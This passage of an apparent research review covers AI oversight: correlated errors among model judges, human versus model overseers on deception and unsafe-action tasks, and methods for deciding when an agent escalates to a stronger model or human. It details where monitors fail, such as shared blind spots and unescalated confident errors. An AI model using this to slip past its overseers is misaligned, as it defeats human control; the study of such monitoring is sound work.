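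Kohli calculates that independent judges would have reached 94% accuracy as a panel and that the difficulty of the sentence pairs explains only 6.8% of the shortfall. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed, so if a pair is easy for people and hard for every model, the models' joint failure counts as unexplained correlation. The result is better evidence that the same things are hard for different models, including things that people find easy, than that difficulty matters little. For example, in about half of the 51 joint failures, the models reported a contradiction where most people saw none.

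Using models from different companies did not make the judges' errors independent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated pair, with a phi of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the panel's phi to 0.456 and lowered its accuracy to 69.2%.

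### Why better vote-weighting did not help

The panel gave the wrong answer on 280 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. Every judge was wrong on 51 of these, so no weighting of the votes could have produced the right answer. At least one judge was right on the other 229. Weighting can correct these errors only if the same judges are regularly right when the panel is wrong, because each judge's weight is the same in every case.

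Kohli's judges had similar accuracies, between 64% and 72%, so weighting votes by accuracy changed few outcomes and raised the panel's accuracy only to 72.2%. A second method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes, without using known answers. It lowered accuracy to 70.7%, probably because judges that make the same errors make each other look reliable.

Across the four tasks, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy Kohli predicted for independent judges. A third method gave less weight to judges whose errors were highly correlated with the others'. It raised accuracy on chatbot replies from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on explanations from 88.7% to 86.2%. Correlations measured on one set of cases were too unstable to rely on for the next set.

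### Are people more independent?

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators have 5.8 effective votes on the main sentence set, 4.8 on the second and 4.0 on the explanations. Those figures imply a phi of about 0.08 to 0.16 between two people, less than half the models' 0.33 to 0.39.

The comparison favours people, however, because the reference standard is their own most common answer. If most people make the same mistake, it counts as the right answer, and any model that avoids it counts as wrong. Careless slips also lower phi because different people make them on different cases, so annotators who often click the wrong button will look independent even if they are poor overseers.

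*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) gives some evidence that people and models make mistakes in different subjects. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had more trouble counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. A reviewer attributed 244 of 248 wrong human answers to mistakes by the person rather than faults in the question. The people and the models answered different sets of questions, so only the ranking of subjects by difficulty can be compared.

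Other tasks mislead both people and models. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem could make both more or less accurate. The mistakes were also very consistent across models. A human overseer's errors may therefore differ from a model's on some tasks and closely resemble them on others.

### More accurate models, higher correlation

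*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models on choosing between two replies. The table compares panels on 400 pairs from a general benchmark, and the last column shows majority accuracy on 300 safety-related pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Phi | Effective votes | Majority accuracy | Majority accuracy, safety pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
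| The same three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

On the general benchmark, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were all wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. On the safety pairs, their majority vote was right 68.0% of the time, slightly below their average individual accuracy of 71%.

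The three leading models have a higher phi than the small models but share fewer errors in total. Two judges with the small models' error rate of 34% and phi of 0.20 would both be wrong on about 16% of cases. With the leading models' error rate of 8% and phi of 0.56, both would be wrong on about 5%. But one leading model would catch only about 40% of another's errors, while one small model would catch about 53% of another's. As models improve, an overseer of the same kind has fewer errors to catch but can catch a smaller share of them.

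The cause is still unclear. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult the small models found each case, the correlation among the leading models hardly changed on the general benchmark. They also further trained three small models on preference data, and phi fell slightly instead of rising. This is evidence against such training being the only cause, though the experiment was much smaller than the training of a leading model.

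A developer might still be able to identify models that fail differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a score for how differently two models generate their answers. Pairs with higher scores had less correlated failures, even after controlling for capability. Differences in the meaning of the models' outputs did not predict how correlated their failures were after controlling for capability and the new score.

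### People and models on safety tasks

Shi and colleagues made the most direct comparison of people and models as overseers. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 crowd workers on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some questions asked whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task, while others tested factual knowledge, reasoning or fairness. Each human answer was the most common choice of a committee of three.

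On the 3,163 questions held out for testing, the errors of the two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, were more correlated with each other (phi = 0.60) than the committees' errors were with a model's (phi = 0.41). The committees could have corrected Sonnet on 12.7% of all 3,957 questions.

The mistakes that the human committees corrected, and the ones they introduced, differed by task. In one group of household tasks, the committees correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that the committees accepted. But the committees also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused only one that they accepted. In reports by an AI trader with inside information, the committees mostly corrected false alarms. Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive that the committees judged correctly, and the committees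 made this mistake on only two reports that Sonnet judged correctly. Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that the committees missed.

The crowd workers were not trained overseers, and a specialist might correct more errors or different ones. The researchers looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected several safety tests because models already scored about 95% or more. The 12.7% therefore applies to questions selected because models fail them. If a model errs on only 5% of cases in ordinary use, a person can correct its answers in at most 5% of cases.

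### Choosing between the person and the model

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human–model pairing. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

One reason is that confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. In comparisons between one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, its stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time. The figure was 68% for Gemini's stated confidence and 64% for the level of agreement within a human committee. One selection rule, fitted to Gemini and the unassisted committees, always chose Gemini's answer, so it missed all 418 cases where a committee could have corrected Gemini.

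The missed corrections were concentrated in tasks about deception and unsafe actions. Three selection methods, one using confidence and two using the content of the question, all missed the same 59% or so of the human corrections on these tasks, compared with 3–4% on the others. On 39 unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five. All three people answered correctly, but the consistency-based rule settled ties in favour of the model.

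Selection worked better in a fact-checking study by Google DeepMind. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI fact-checker with crowd workers on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, and the workers' majority answer was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the workers were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Using the human answer for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

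This was possible because the AI's confidence, which the researchers measured by sampling its answer 50 times, matched its accuracy fairly well, and because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences where the AI was unsure. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the result, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a smaller gain across varied tasks, where combining people's answers with the AI's added only 0.4 points to the AI's accuracy. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of those questions.

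### AI help makes people repeat the AI's errors

Shi and colleagues gave other crowd workers two kinds of AI help. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three answers in random order, each with a short justification but no confidence score. In the second, Gemini broke the question into parts, filled in the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the worker.

| Committees' accuracy | No help | Sonnet's suggested answers | Gemini's subtasks |
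|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Sonnet's suggestions hardly changed the committees' overall accuracy, because the committees did better on the questions Sonnet got right and worse on those it got wrong. But the share of all questions on which a person could have corrected Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%, so a perfect selector would reach about 72.4% instead of 78.0%. Gemini's help raised the committees' overall accuracy by two points, but they corrected far fewer of Gemini's errors than they did without it.

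The published percentages imply that, with AI help, the correlation (phi) between the committees' errors and the helping model's rose from 0.39 to about 0.62 for Sonnet and from about 0.41 to 0.68 for Gemini. The committees' errors then overlapped with the helping model's at least as much as the two models' errors did with each other.

People often failed to choose the right answer even when it was on the screen. On the deception questions where Sonnet's preferred suggestion was wrong but another was right, only 11% of the people who picked a suggestion chose the right one. Gemini's subtasks were meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but Gemini had already filled in 96% of them on the cultural knowledge questions.

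The drop of 16 percentage points fits the earlier evidence that people follow wrong suggestions, but it may not be entirely due to the models' help. The researchers ran the assisted and unassisted conditions as separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also sorted questions by whether the model had answered wrongly on its own, but the model sometimes gave people a different answer when advising them. For factual and cultural questions, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they were helping people.

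In the fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues avoided this problem, at least for a time, by showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its reasoning or verdict. On the sentences where the AI was unsure, this raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right and made no significant difference when the verdict was wrong. Showing the reasoning and verdict as well raised accuracy further when the AI was right but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

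Combining the AI's confident answers with those of people who saw only the evidence gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%. Practice may explain some of that improvement, since the assisted experiment came later and many of the same people could take part. In a later round with more practised workers, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy.

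### Should a developer choose an accurate overseer or a different one?

In Shi and colleagues' results, two overseers for Sonnet are almost equally accurate, but their errors overlap with Sonnet's to different degrees. Sonnet alone answered 67.0% of the test questions correctly.

| | Gemini as overseer | Three people as overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's accuracy | 64.9% | 64.6% |
| Phi with Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.41 |
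| Rescues available | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Wrongful overrides possible | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Accuracy with a perfect selector | 74.9% | 79.1% |

The committees could correct about 50% more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini could. But always replacing Sonnet's answer with the overseer's would lower accuracy by more than two points, whether the overseer was Gemini or a committee. The committees' different errors would help only under a decision rule that makes use of the difference. For example, if either Sonnet or the committee could stop the household robot, the robot would avoid those 48 additional unsafe tasks but would also refuse 15 tasks unnecessarily.

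An overseer that makes different mistakes is much less useful if it is also far less accurate. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation between errors (phi) averaged only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open model, compared with 0.42 between leading models from different companies. With error rates of 11% for a leading model and 34% for a small one, the small model could correct a leading model's mistake in about 6.2% of all cases, and another leading model could do so in about 5.7%. But the small model would also be wrong when the first model was right in 29% of all cases, compared with 5.7% for the other leading model.

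If an overseer has the final say, the developer should therefore choose it mainly for its accuracy on the cases that reach it. If the overseer can only raise an objection, or if a reliable check can settle disagreements, a less accurate overseer that makes different errors may be better. The number of companies represented on a panel, or how often its members agree, is a poor basis for either choice.

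A more direct method is to count, on cases with known answers, how often the overseer corrects a wrong decision and how often it overturns a right one. In Kohli's data, the estimate of effective votes settled after about 200 to 300 cases, but those judges were wrong about a third of the time. If the first decision-maker errs on only 1% of cases, 300 cases will contain about three errors, too few to tell how reliably an overseer would catch them.

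## Which cases should be sent up, and how often does a stronger model rescue them?

In a large Swedish trial, radiologists with AI support gave about a tenth of mammograms a second reading and found more cancers than standard double reading did. Language models are poorer at picking the cases that need another opinion. No one sets the thresholds at which they escalate, and they rarely escalate when they are confident but wrong. The overseer may also fail on the same cases as the first model. In one experiment, a larger model rescued only 54 of a smaller model's 97 failures.

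### A trial that sent one mammogram in ten to two readers

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which ran at four sites in southwest Sweden in 2021 and 2022. After each mammogram, a computer randomly assigned the woman to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. An AI system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. In both groups, second readers could see the first reader's assessment.

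The AI therefore selected examinations for a second reading before anyone had looked at the images. Readers could still refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists reassessed it. The software failed for 342 women, who received standard double reading.

The final results cover 105,915 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the readings, recalls and cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added the interval cancers after two years of follow-up.

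| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading required 44% fewer readings. The trial mainly tested whether it would raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly ruled out an increase of more than 20%, but it did not establish a reduction.

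The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. About two thirds of it came from the 76 additional cancers found at screening and the rest from the 11 fewer interval cancers. In total, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so most of the 65 extra diagnoses were probably cancers that would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, and others harmless ones.

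The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Screening found 53 more invasive cancers in the AI group, including 21 more of the subtypes that Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* calls aggressive. It also found 23 more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ in that group, about half of them high-grade.

### Did the triage or the AI's marks make the difference?

MASAI cannot separate the two because it tested several changes together. Radiologists in the AI group saw the risk score of every examination. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also see marks around suspicious areas, which they were supposed to switch on only after reading the images without them. They also had instructions to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

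Triage alone is unlikely to explain the extra cancers detected, because standard reading already gave every woman two readers. It could help only if radiologists are more alert when they know a list of images contains many cancers. The marks, the scores and the recall instruction are more likely explanations.

Triage explains most of the saved readings, and it may cause few cancers to be missed. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. In England, about 9% of the cancers found were flagged only by the second reader. If that proportion held at every score, removing the second reader from scores 1 to 9 would miss about 1% of the cancers found at screening.

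A trial could test this directly by using triage without marks for some women and marks without triage for others. In ScreenTrustCAD, a study that Lehnen and colleagues describe, radiologists did not see the AI's results, so marks could not influence them, and the AI could send a case to a consensus meeting by itself. But every woman still had two human readers, so the study does not test what happens when most women have only one.

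### How language models decide when to ask

Many AI agents decide for themselves when to escalate. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studied this choice in eight language models, using records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a human.

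In most runs, the prompt also gave the accuracy of a simple rule on similar cases, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers then estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half of its cases, which they call its implicit threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
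| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% comes from extending a fitted line. It means the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were certain to be right.

Model size did not predict how readily a model escalated. The larger Qwen model escalated far more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini escalated far less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. If an error is four times as bad as an escalation and the human is always right, the threshold rule is to escalate whenever the model's chance of being right is below 75%. By that standard, GPT-5-mini would escalate too rarely and GPT-5-nano too often.

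The models also misjudged their own accuracy. To estimate how accurate a model believed it was, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the stated accuracy from the prompt and measured how often the model escalated. They then found the stated accuracy at which it had previously escalated equally often. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

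GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with a self-estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its self-estimate was up to 38 percentage points too low on some loan applications and up to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. The method is indirect, and a model may escalate for reasons other than doubt. Some models' escalation rates also rose and fell irregularly as the stated accuracy increased.

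A model's confidence in its own accuracy was largely unrelated to how readily it escalated. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy but still escalated very readily. A developer therefore needs to measure both.

### What prompting and training changed

The researchers next tried to teach two of the models the right threshold for escalating when an error counted as four times as bad as escalating. The table gives the share of cases in which each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

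| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Prompt states the cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning before answering | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked better than prompting. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that used the accuracy given in the prompt to calculate the expected cost of acting, then compared it with the cost of asking. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on the film choices, which the training had left out.

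However, the model had learned the arithmetic but not how to recognise its own errors. When the prompt omitted the accuracy, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly about 84% of the time. The 84% figure overstates its judgement, because almost any estimate leads to the right choice when the penalties are extreme. When the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for asking, the model chose correctly only 48–68% of the time.

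### The tasks that both models fail

Even a model that knows it is failing needs an overseer that can do better. Shaikh measured how often this is true for two programming models from the same family, Qwen2.5-Coder. One has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and the other has 7 billion. Both attempted 257 short programming tasks, and automatic tests checked their programs. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one 80.9%. The published figures imply these counts:

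| | Larger model right | Larger model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 154 | 6 |
| Small model wrong | 54 | 43 |

Both models failed 43 tasks (17% of the total), so no rule for choosing between them can reduce the error rate below 17%. A perfect selector would solve the other 214 tasks (83.3%), only six more than the larger model solves alone.

The larger model's average accuracy of 80.9% overstates how much it can help. It solved 96% of the tasks that the small model could do, but only 56% of those that the small model failed. The two models' errors are correlated (phi = 0.50). If the small model used the 80.9% average as the overseer's reliability in the threshold rule, it would escalate too many of the hardest tasks.

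Shaikh trained a simple statistical model to predict success from the small model's uncertainty about each token as it wrote. When the predicted chance of success fell below 50%, the larger model took over. This happened on 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through the small model's answer. Overall accuracy rose to 74.7%, whereas escalating the same share of tasks at random would have given about 69%. Escalating based on the predictions gained about 32 correct answers over the small model alone, while random escalation would have gained about 18.

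With early escalation, the two models together also generated 2% less text than the small model alone, because the small model abandoned many answers early. Waiting for the small model to finish each answer before deciding whether to escalate took 41% more text than the small model alone, for about the same accuracy. But these figures count text from both models equally, and the larger model needs several times as much computation per token. The experiment also used only one set of tasks and one pair of models.

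### Why confident errors reduce escalation

A model that escalates only when it is unsure will not escalate its confident errors. In Shaikh's experiment, the small model was more uncertain early in its answers on tasks it went on to fail, but between about 25% and 55% of the way through, this difference disappeared and briefly reversed. The model was confident in some wrong answers and very uncertain while producing some right ones.

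If a model becomes confident in more of its errors, it will escalate fewer cases just when it needs more help. In the earlier example, the first decision-maker had doubts about 200 of 1,000 cases, and those included 60 of its 100 errors. Suppose it starts making 30 of those 60 errors with high confidence, perhaps because it has learned a plausible but wrong method. It now escalates 170 cases instead of 200, and the errors among the cases it keeps rise from 40 to 70. A manager who tracks only the escalation rate may wrongly think the work has become easier.

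A threshold strict enough to catch the model's confident errors would also catch its confident correct answers, so the model would escalate nearly everything. Pathologists face a similar limit, since about 70% of their errors were in readings they felt confident about.

The developer therefore needs evidence besides the model's confidence. Shaikh suggests checking whether other models agree, though this won't reveal errors that the models share. The developer can also escalate a small random sample of the confident cases. The sample will catch few of the errors, but it lets the developer estimate how many there are.

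### Learning when to ask an advisor

Sowietzki and colleagues' controller, ARIA, tracks only how far the task has progressed (four stages), whether the latest output contains an error, is clean or doesn't exist yet, and whether the working model has already received advice. This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible situations.

During training, ARIA sometimes asked the advisor and sometimes did not. For each situation, it recorded how often the task eventually succeeded after each choice and subtracted a small penalty for every consultation. In the tests, it asked whenever asking had scored higher in training.

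The working model was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the advisor was the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers tested them on 50 software repairs, 50 command-line tasks and 40 customer service tasks, and ran each set three times. Most methods allowed up to four consultations per task. The table gives the success rate and the cost of running the whole set once.

| Method | Software repairs | Command line | Customer service |
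|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 18.0% ($11.5) | 21.3% ($9.8) | 72.5% ($5.1) |
| Ask at random | 28.0% ($17.3) | 30.7% ($22.3) | 85.8% ($8.2) |
| The agent system decides for itself | 29.3% ($15.8) | 30.0% ($18.5) | 87.5% ($6.2) |
| Ask at every opportunity | 34.0% ($21.4) | 35.3% ($27.9) | 87.5% ($9.0) |
| Ask at the start, at the end and when stuck | 41.3% ($21.5) | 34.7% ($27.5) | 83.3% ($7.1) |
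| ARIA | 48.0% ($22.1) | 34.7% ($24.9) | 93.3% ($7.8) |
| Stronger model does the whole task | 62.0% ($45.9) | 51.3% ($61.0) | 98.3% ($22.5) |

The software results are good evidence that when a model asks for help matters. Random asking, the fixed rule and ARIA all used between 2.5 and 2.8 consultations per task, but their success rates were 28%, 41% and 48%. On the command-line tasks, ARIA only matched the fixed rule's success rate, though at a slightly lower cost. ARIA's success rate typically varied by three to five percentage points between runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

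ARIA's advantage over asking at every opportunity depends on the limit of four consultations. An agent that asks every time can use up its allowance before a long task ends. When the researchers raised the limit to ten, asking at every opportunity solved 54.7% of the software tasks for about $28, making it more successful but more expensive than ARIA. On customer service tasks, the higher limit reduced the success rate.

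When the agent system decided for itself when to ask for advice, it asked only 0.4 to 0.6 times per task on average, which left many tasks with none. Most of these requests came in the last third of the task. On customer service tasks, 76% did, compared with 7% for ARIA.

Because ARIA made some of its training choices at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of advice in particular situations. One of the largest effects came when an agent had not yet asked for advice and was about to submit a software repair that had produced no visible error. Asking at that point raised its chance of success by an estimated 54 percentage points (uncertainty range 15 to 85). An agent that asks only when it sees an error message or is unsure would probably not ask then.

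Advice can also fail because the agent ignores it. In 58% of the software tasks that ARIA still failed, the main problem was that the working model did not act on relevant input. An AI judge classified the failures by cause, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 35 of the 40 sampled. The reviewer confirmed that useful advice had reached the working model in the cases checked. Developers who want more rescues may therefore need to improve how the agent uses advice, as well as when it asks for it.

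### Handing the whole task to a stronger agent

An agent cannot ignore an overseer that takes over its task completely. In *LEASH*, Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of takeover on 262 everyday computer tasks, such as editing a presentation or installing an extension. A smaller agent began each task, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 could take over and finish it.

LEASH uses the smaller agent's hidden states, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it works. The researchers first recorded these on a separate set of tasks and noted which attempts succeeded and which failed. On a new task, LEASH measures how close the current hidden state is to each group:

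failure score = squared distance from past successes − squared distance from past failures

A high score means the agent's state looks more like its states in past failures. LEASH checks the score before the task begins and after every action, and hands the task over as soon as the score passes a threshold. The researchers set the thresholds to hand over about half of the tasks, but the actual share ranged from 43% to 64%.

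The smaller agent then follows Opus's work, and LEASH checks the smaller agent's hidden state every third step. If the score is high, LEASH discards Opus's next action and has Opus reconsider with more reasoning.

| Smaller agent | Success alone | Random escalation | LEASH | LEASH cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 42.4% | 60.0% | 67.2% | $0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 37.4% | 61.7% | 73.7% | $0.41 |
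| Nemotron-3 | 45.0% | 55.4% | 66.0% | $0.35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.9% | 63.3% | 69.9% | $0.36 |

Opus alone succeeded on 72.9% of the tasks at $0.51 per task. The best LEASH combination matched that success rate for about a fifth less. Random escalation sent up nearly the same share of tasks as LEASH and was cheaper in every row, so the differences in success rate overstate LEASH's value for money. At equal cost, LEASH with Qwen3.5-35B still had a success rate about nine percentage points higher than random escalation.

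Only part of that lead comes from choosing the right tasks. Without the observer, the success rate with Qwen3.5-35B was 67.9%, so the checks after the handover account for roughly half of the 12-point advantage over random escalation. Of the 31 tasks where the observer stepped in, 64.5% succeeded, compared with 48.4% of the same tasks in a run without an observer. The difference is only five tasks, and the researchers say their experiment doesn't isolate the observer's effect.

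Timing had a smaller effect than in the software experiment. On tasks that LEASH often escalated, it succeeded 64.6% of the time and cost $0.67 per task. When the researchers shuffled the handover times across tasks, success fell to 60.4% and the cost rose to $0.79. In one example, the smaller agent kept clicking on an unresponsive menu while trying to change the fonts in a presentation. Opus took over at step 11 and finished the task by writing a short program. With only a planner to help it, the smaller agent ran out of its 50 allowed actions.

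The failure score predicts failure only modestly better than guessing. In tests on two of the smaller agents, it ranked a failing stretch of work above a successful one 61% of the time for Nemotron-3 and 58% for Qwen3.8-27B, where guessing would give 50%. Modest predictions can still help, because handing over a task that the smaller agent would have completed usually costs money without causing a failure.

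### Predicting failure is different from predicting a rescue

The benefit of escalating a case is the overseer's chance of being right minus the first decision-maker's. Most of these methods estimate only the second number. The following example, with invented figures, shows how this can send the wrong cases up:

| Type of task | First model succeeds | Overseer succeeds | Extra successes per 100 escalated |
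|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 10% | 15% | 5 |
| Moderately hard | 60% | 95% | 35 |

A method that first escalates the tasks most likely to fail will choose the very hard ones. If the developer can escalate only 100 tasks, it will gain five successes instead of 35.

By Shaikh's counts, a perfect predictor of the small model's failures would escalate 97 tasks to obtain 54 rescues. A perfect predictor of rescues would escalate only those 54 and reach the same accuracy with 44% fewer escalations.

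| Method | Estimate for the first decision-maker | Estimate for the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| AI triage, Gommers and colleagues | None; the score estimates the risk of cancer | None |
| Model's own choice, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | Its chance of being right | Assumes the human is always right |
| Uncertainty while writing, Shaikh | Its chance of being right | None in the code experiment; a fixed success rate in the theory |
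| LEASH, Wang and colleagues | How closely its state resembles past failures | None |
| ARIA, Sowietzki and colleagues | Average success without advice now | Average success with advice now |

Wang and colleagues prove that their initial check chooses the best tasks to escalate only under certain conditions, including that the benefit of escalating never falls as the failure score rises. They warn that this condition may not hold when both agents struggle with the same tasks.

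ARIA comes closest to estimating the benefit directly, because it compares what happened with and without advice. But it sorts every task into one of 24 situations, so it cannot distinguish a task that the advisor could rescue from a hopeless one at the same stage. The researchers also excluded from its training the command-line tasks that neither model had ever solved, although 15 of the 50 test tasks were of this kind. ARIA therefore had little chance to learn when asking for advice is useless, which may be one reason it gained less on that set.

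A developer can estimate the missing number by running the overseer on a sample of past cases, including ones the first model kept. Shaikh did this by running the larger model on all 257 tasks. The results show which kinds of failure the overseer can correct, and a controller can then learn to look for those. This may not be easy, since attempts to predict when a person will outperform a model have had mixed results.

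### What would count as a safety result?

The language-model experiments mostly measure whether a model completed a task or made the right choice. These results matter for safety only if the same methods also detect harmful actions. An agent can leak a password while completing its task, and a program that fails its tests may do no damage. The agent may be confident that it is doing what the user wants, so a method designed to detect likely failure may miss the leak.

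A safety experiment would count the harmful actions that escalation prevented, those that still went through, and the harmless actions that it stopped. It would compare selective escalation with never escalating, always escalating and escalating at random, at a similar cost. Timing also matters, because an overseer who takes over at step 11 cannot undo a deletion at step 10.

MASAI is a useful model because its main outcome was a harm, the rate of interval cancers. The researchers followed all the women for two years, including those whose images had only one reader, so they could find cancers that the triage had failed to escalate. They also decided in advance how large an increase in interval cancers they would accept. An earlier check, after about 80,000 women, was less strict. It required only that AI-supported reading find more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women, when standard reading was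 finding about 5.

Measuring rare harms also takes large samples. MASAI recruited more than 100,000 women because fewer than 2 in 1,000 have an interval cancer. LEASH was tested on 262 tasks. If an agent took no harmful actions in that many tasks, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 90 at the usual 95% confidence level. Experimenters can plant harmful actions to make them more common, but these may be easier to recognise than the agent's own mistakes. A convincing test would therefore also check a random sample of the agent's ordinary, unescalated work.

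## Does an overseer get worse the more it is asked?

Mammogram readers in England recalled fewer women as a session went on, but they found about as many cancers. Paid testers asked to approve an AI agent's commands stopped dangerous ones less than a third as often after 50 or more requests as they did early on. The mammogram readers had training, chose their own breaks and started out flagging many harmless cases, so both results may be right.

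### A trial that reversed the second reader's order

Psychologists have studied fading attention, which they call a vigilance decrement, since the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss submarines after about 30 minutes on watch. In the usual form of double reading, two mammogram readers work through the same batch of typically 35 women in the same order. If they experience a vigilance decrement too, this wastes some of their attention, because both are freshest for the women early in the batch and most tired for those late in it.

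If the second reader starts from the other end of the batch, each woman near either end gets one fresh reader. That reader should catch some cancers that the tired one misses. The two readers would disagree more often, arbiters would see more cases, and the programme would find more cancers.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested this with 360 readers in the CO-OPS trial, which also supplied the English data on double reading and blinding. Software randomly chose the order of each batch just before a reader opened it.

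| | Opposite order | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 596,642 | 597,505 |
| Cancers found | 5,272 (0.88%) | 5,212 (0.87%) |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers had hoped to find one extra cancer per 2,000 women (0.5 per 1,000). The uncertainty range ran from 0.2 fewer to 0.4 more per 1,000, so the trial ruled out a gain of that size. Reversing the order also had no effect for the first and last five women in each batch, where it should have mattered most. About 13% of the women in the opposite-order group did not get the planned reading, which could have hidden a small benefit.

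Individual readers were about as likely to find a cancer in the 40th woman as in the first, but the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may have been too short for attention to fade.

### Two hundred mammograms without a break

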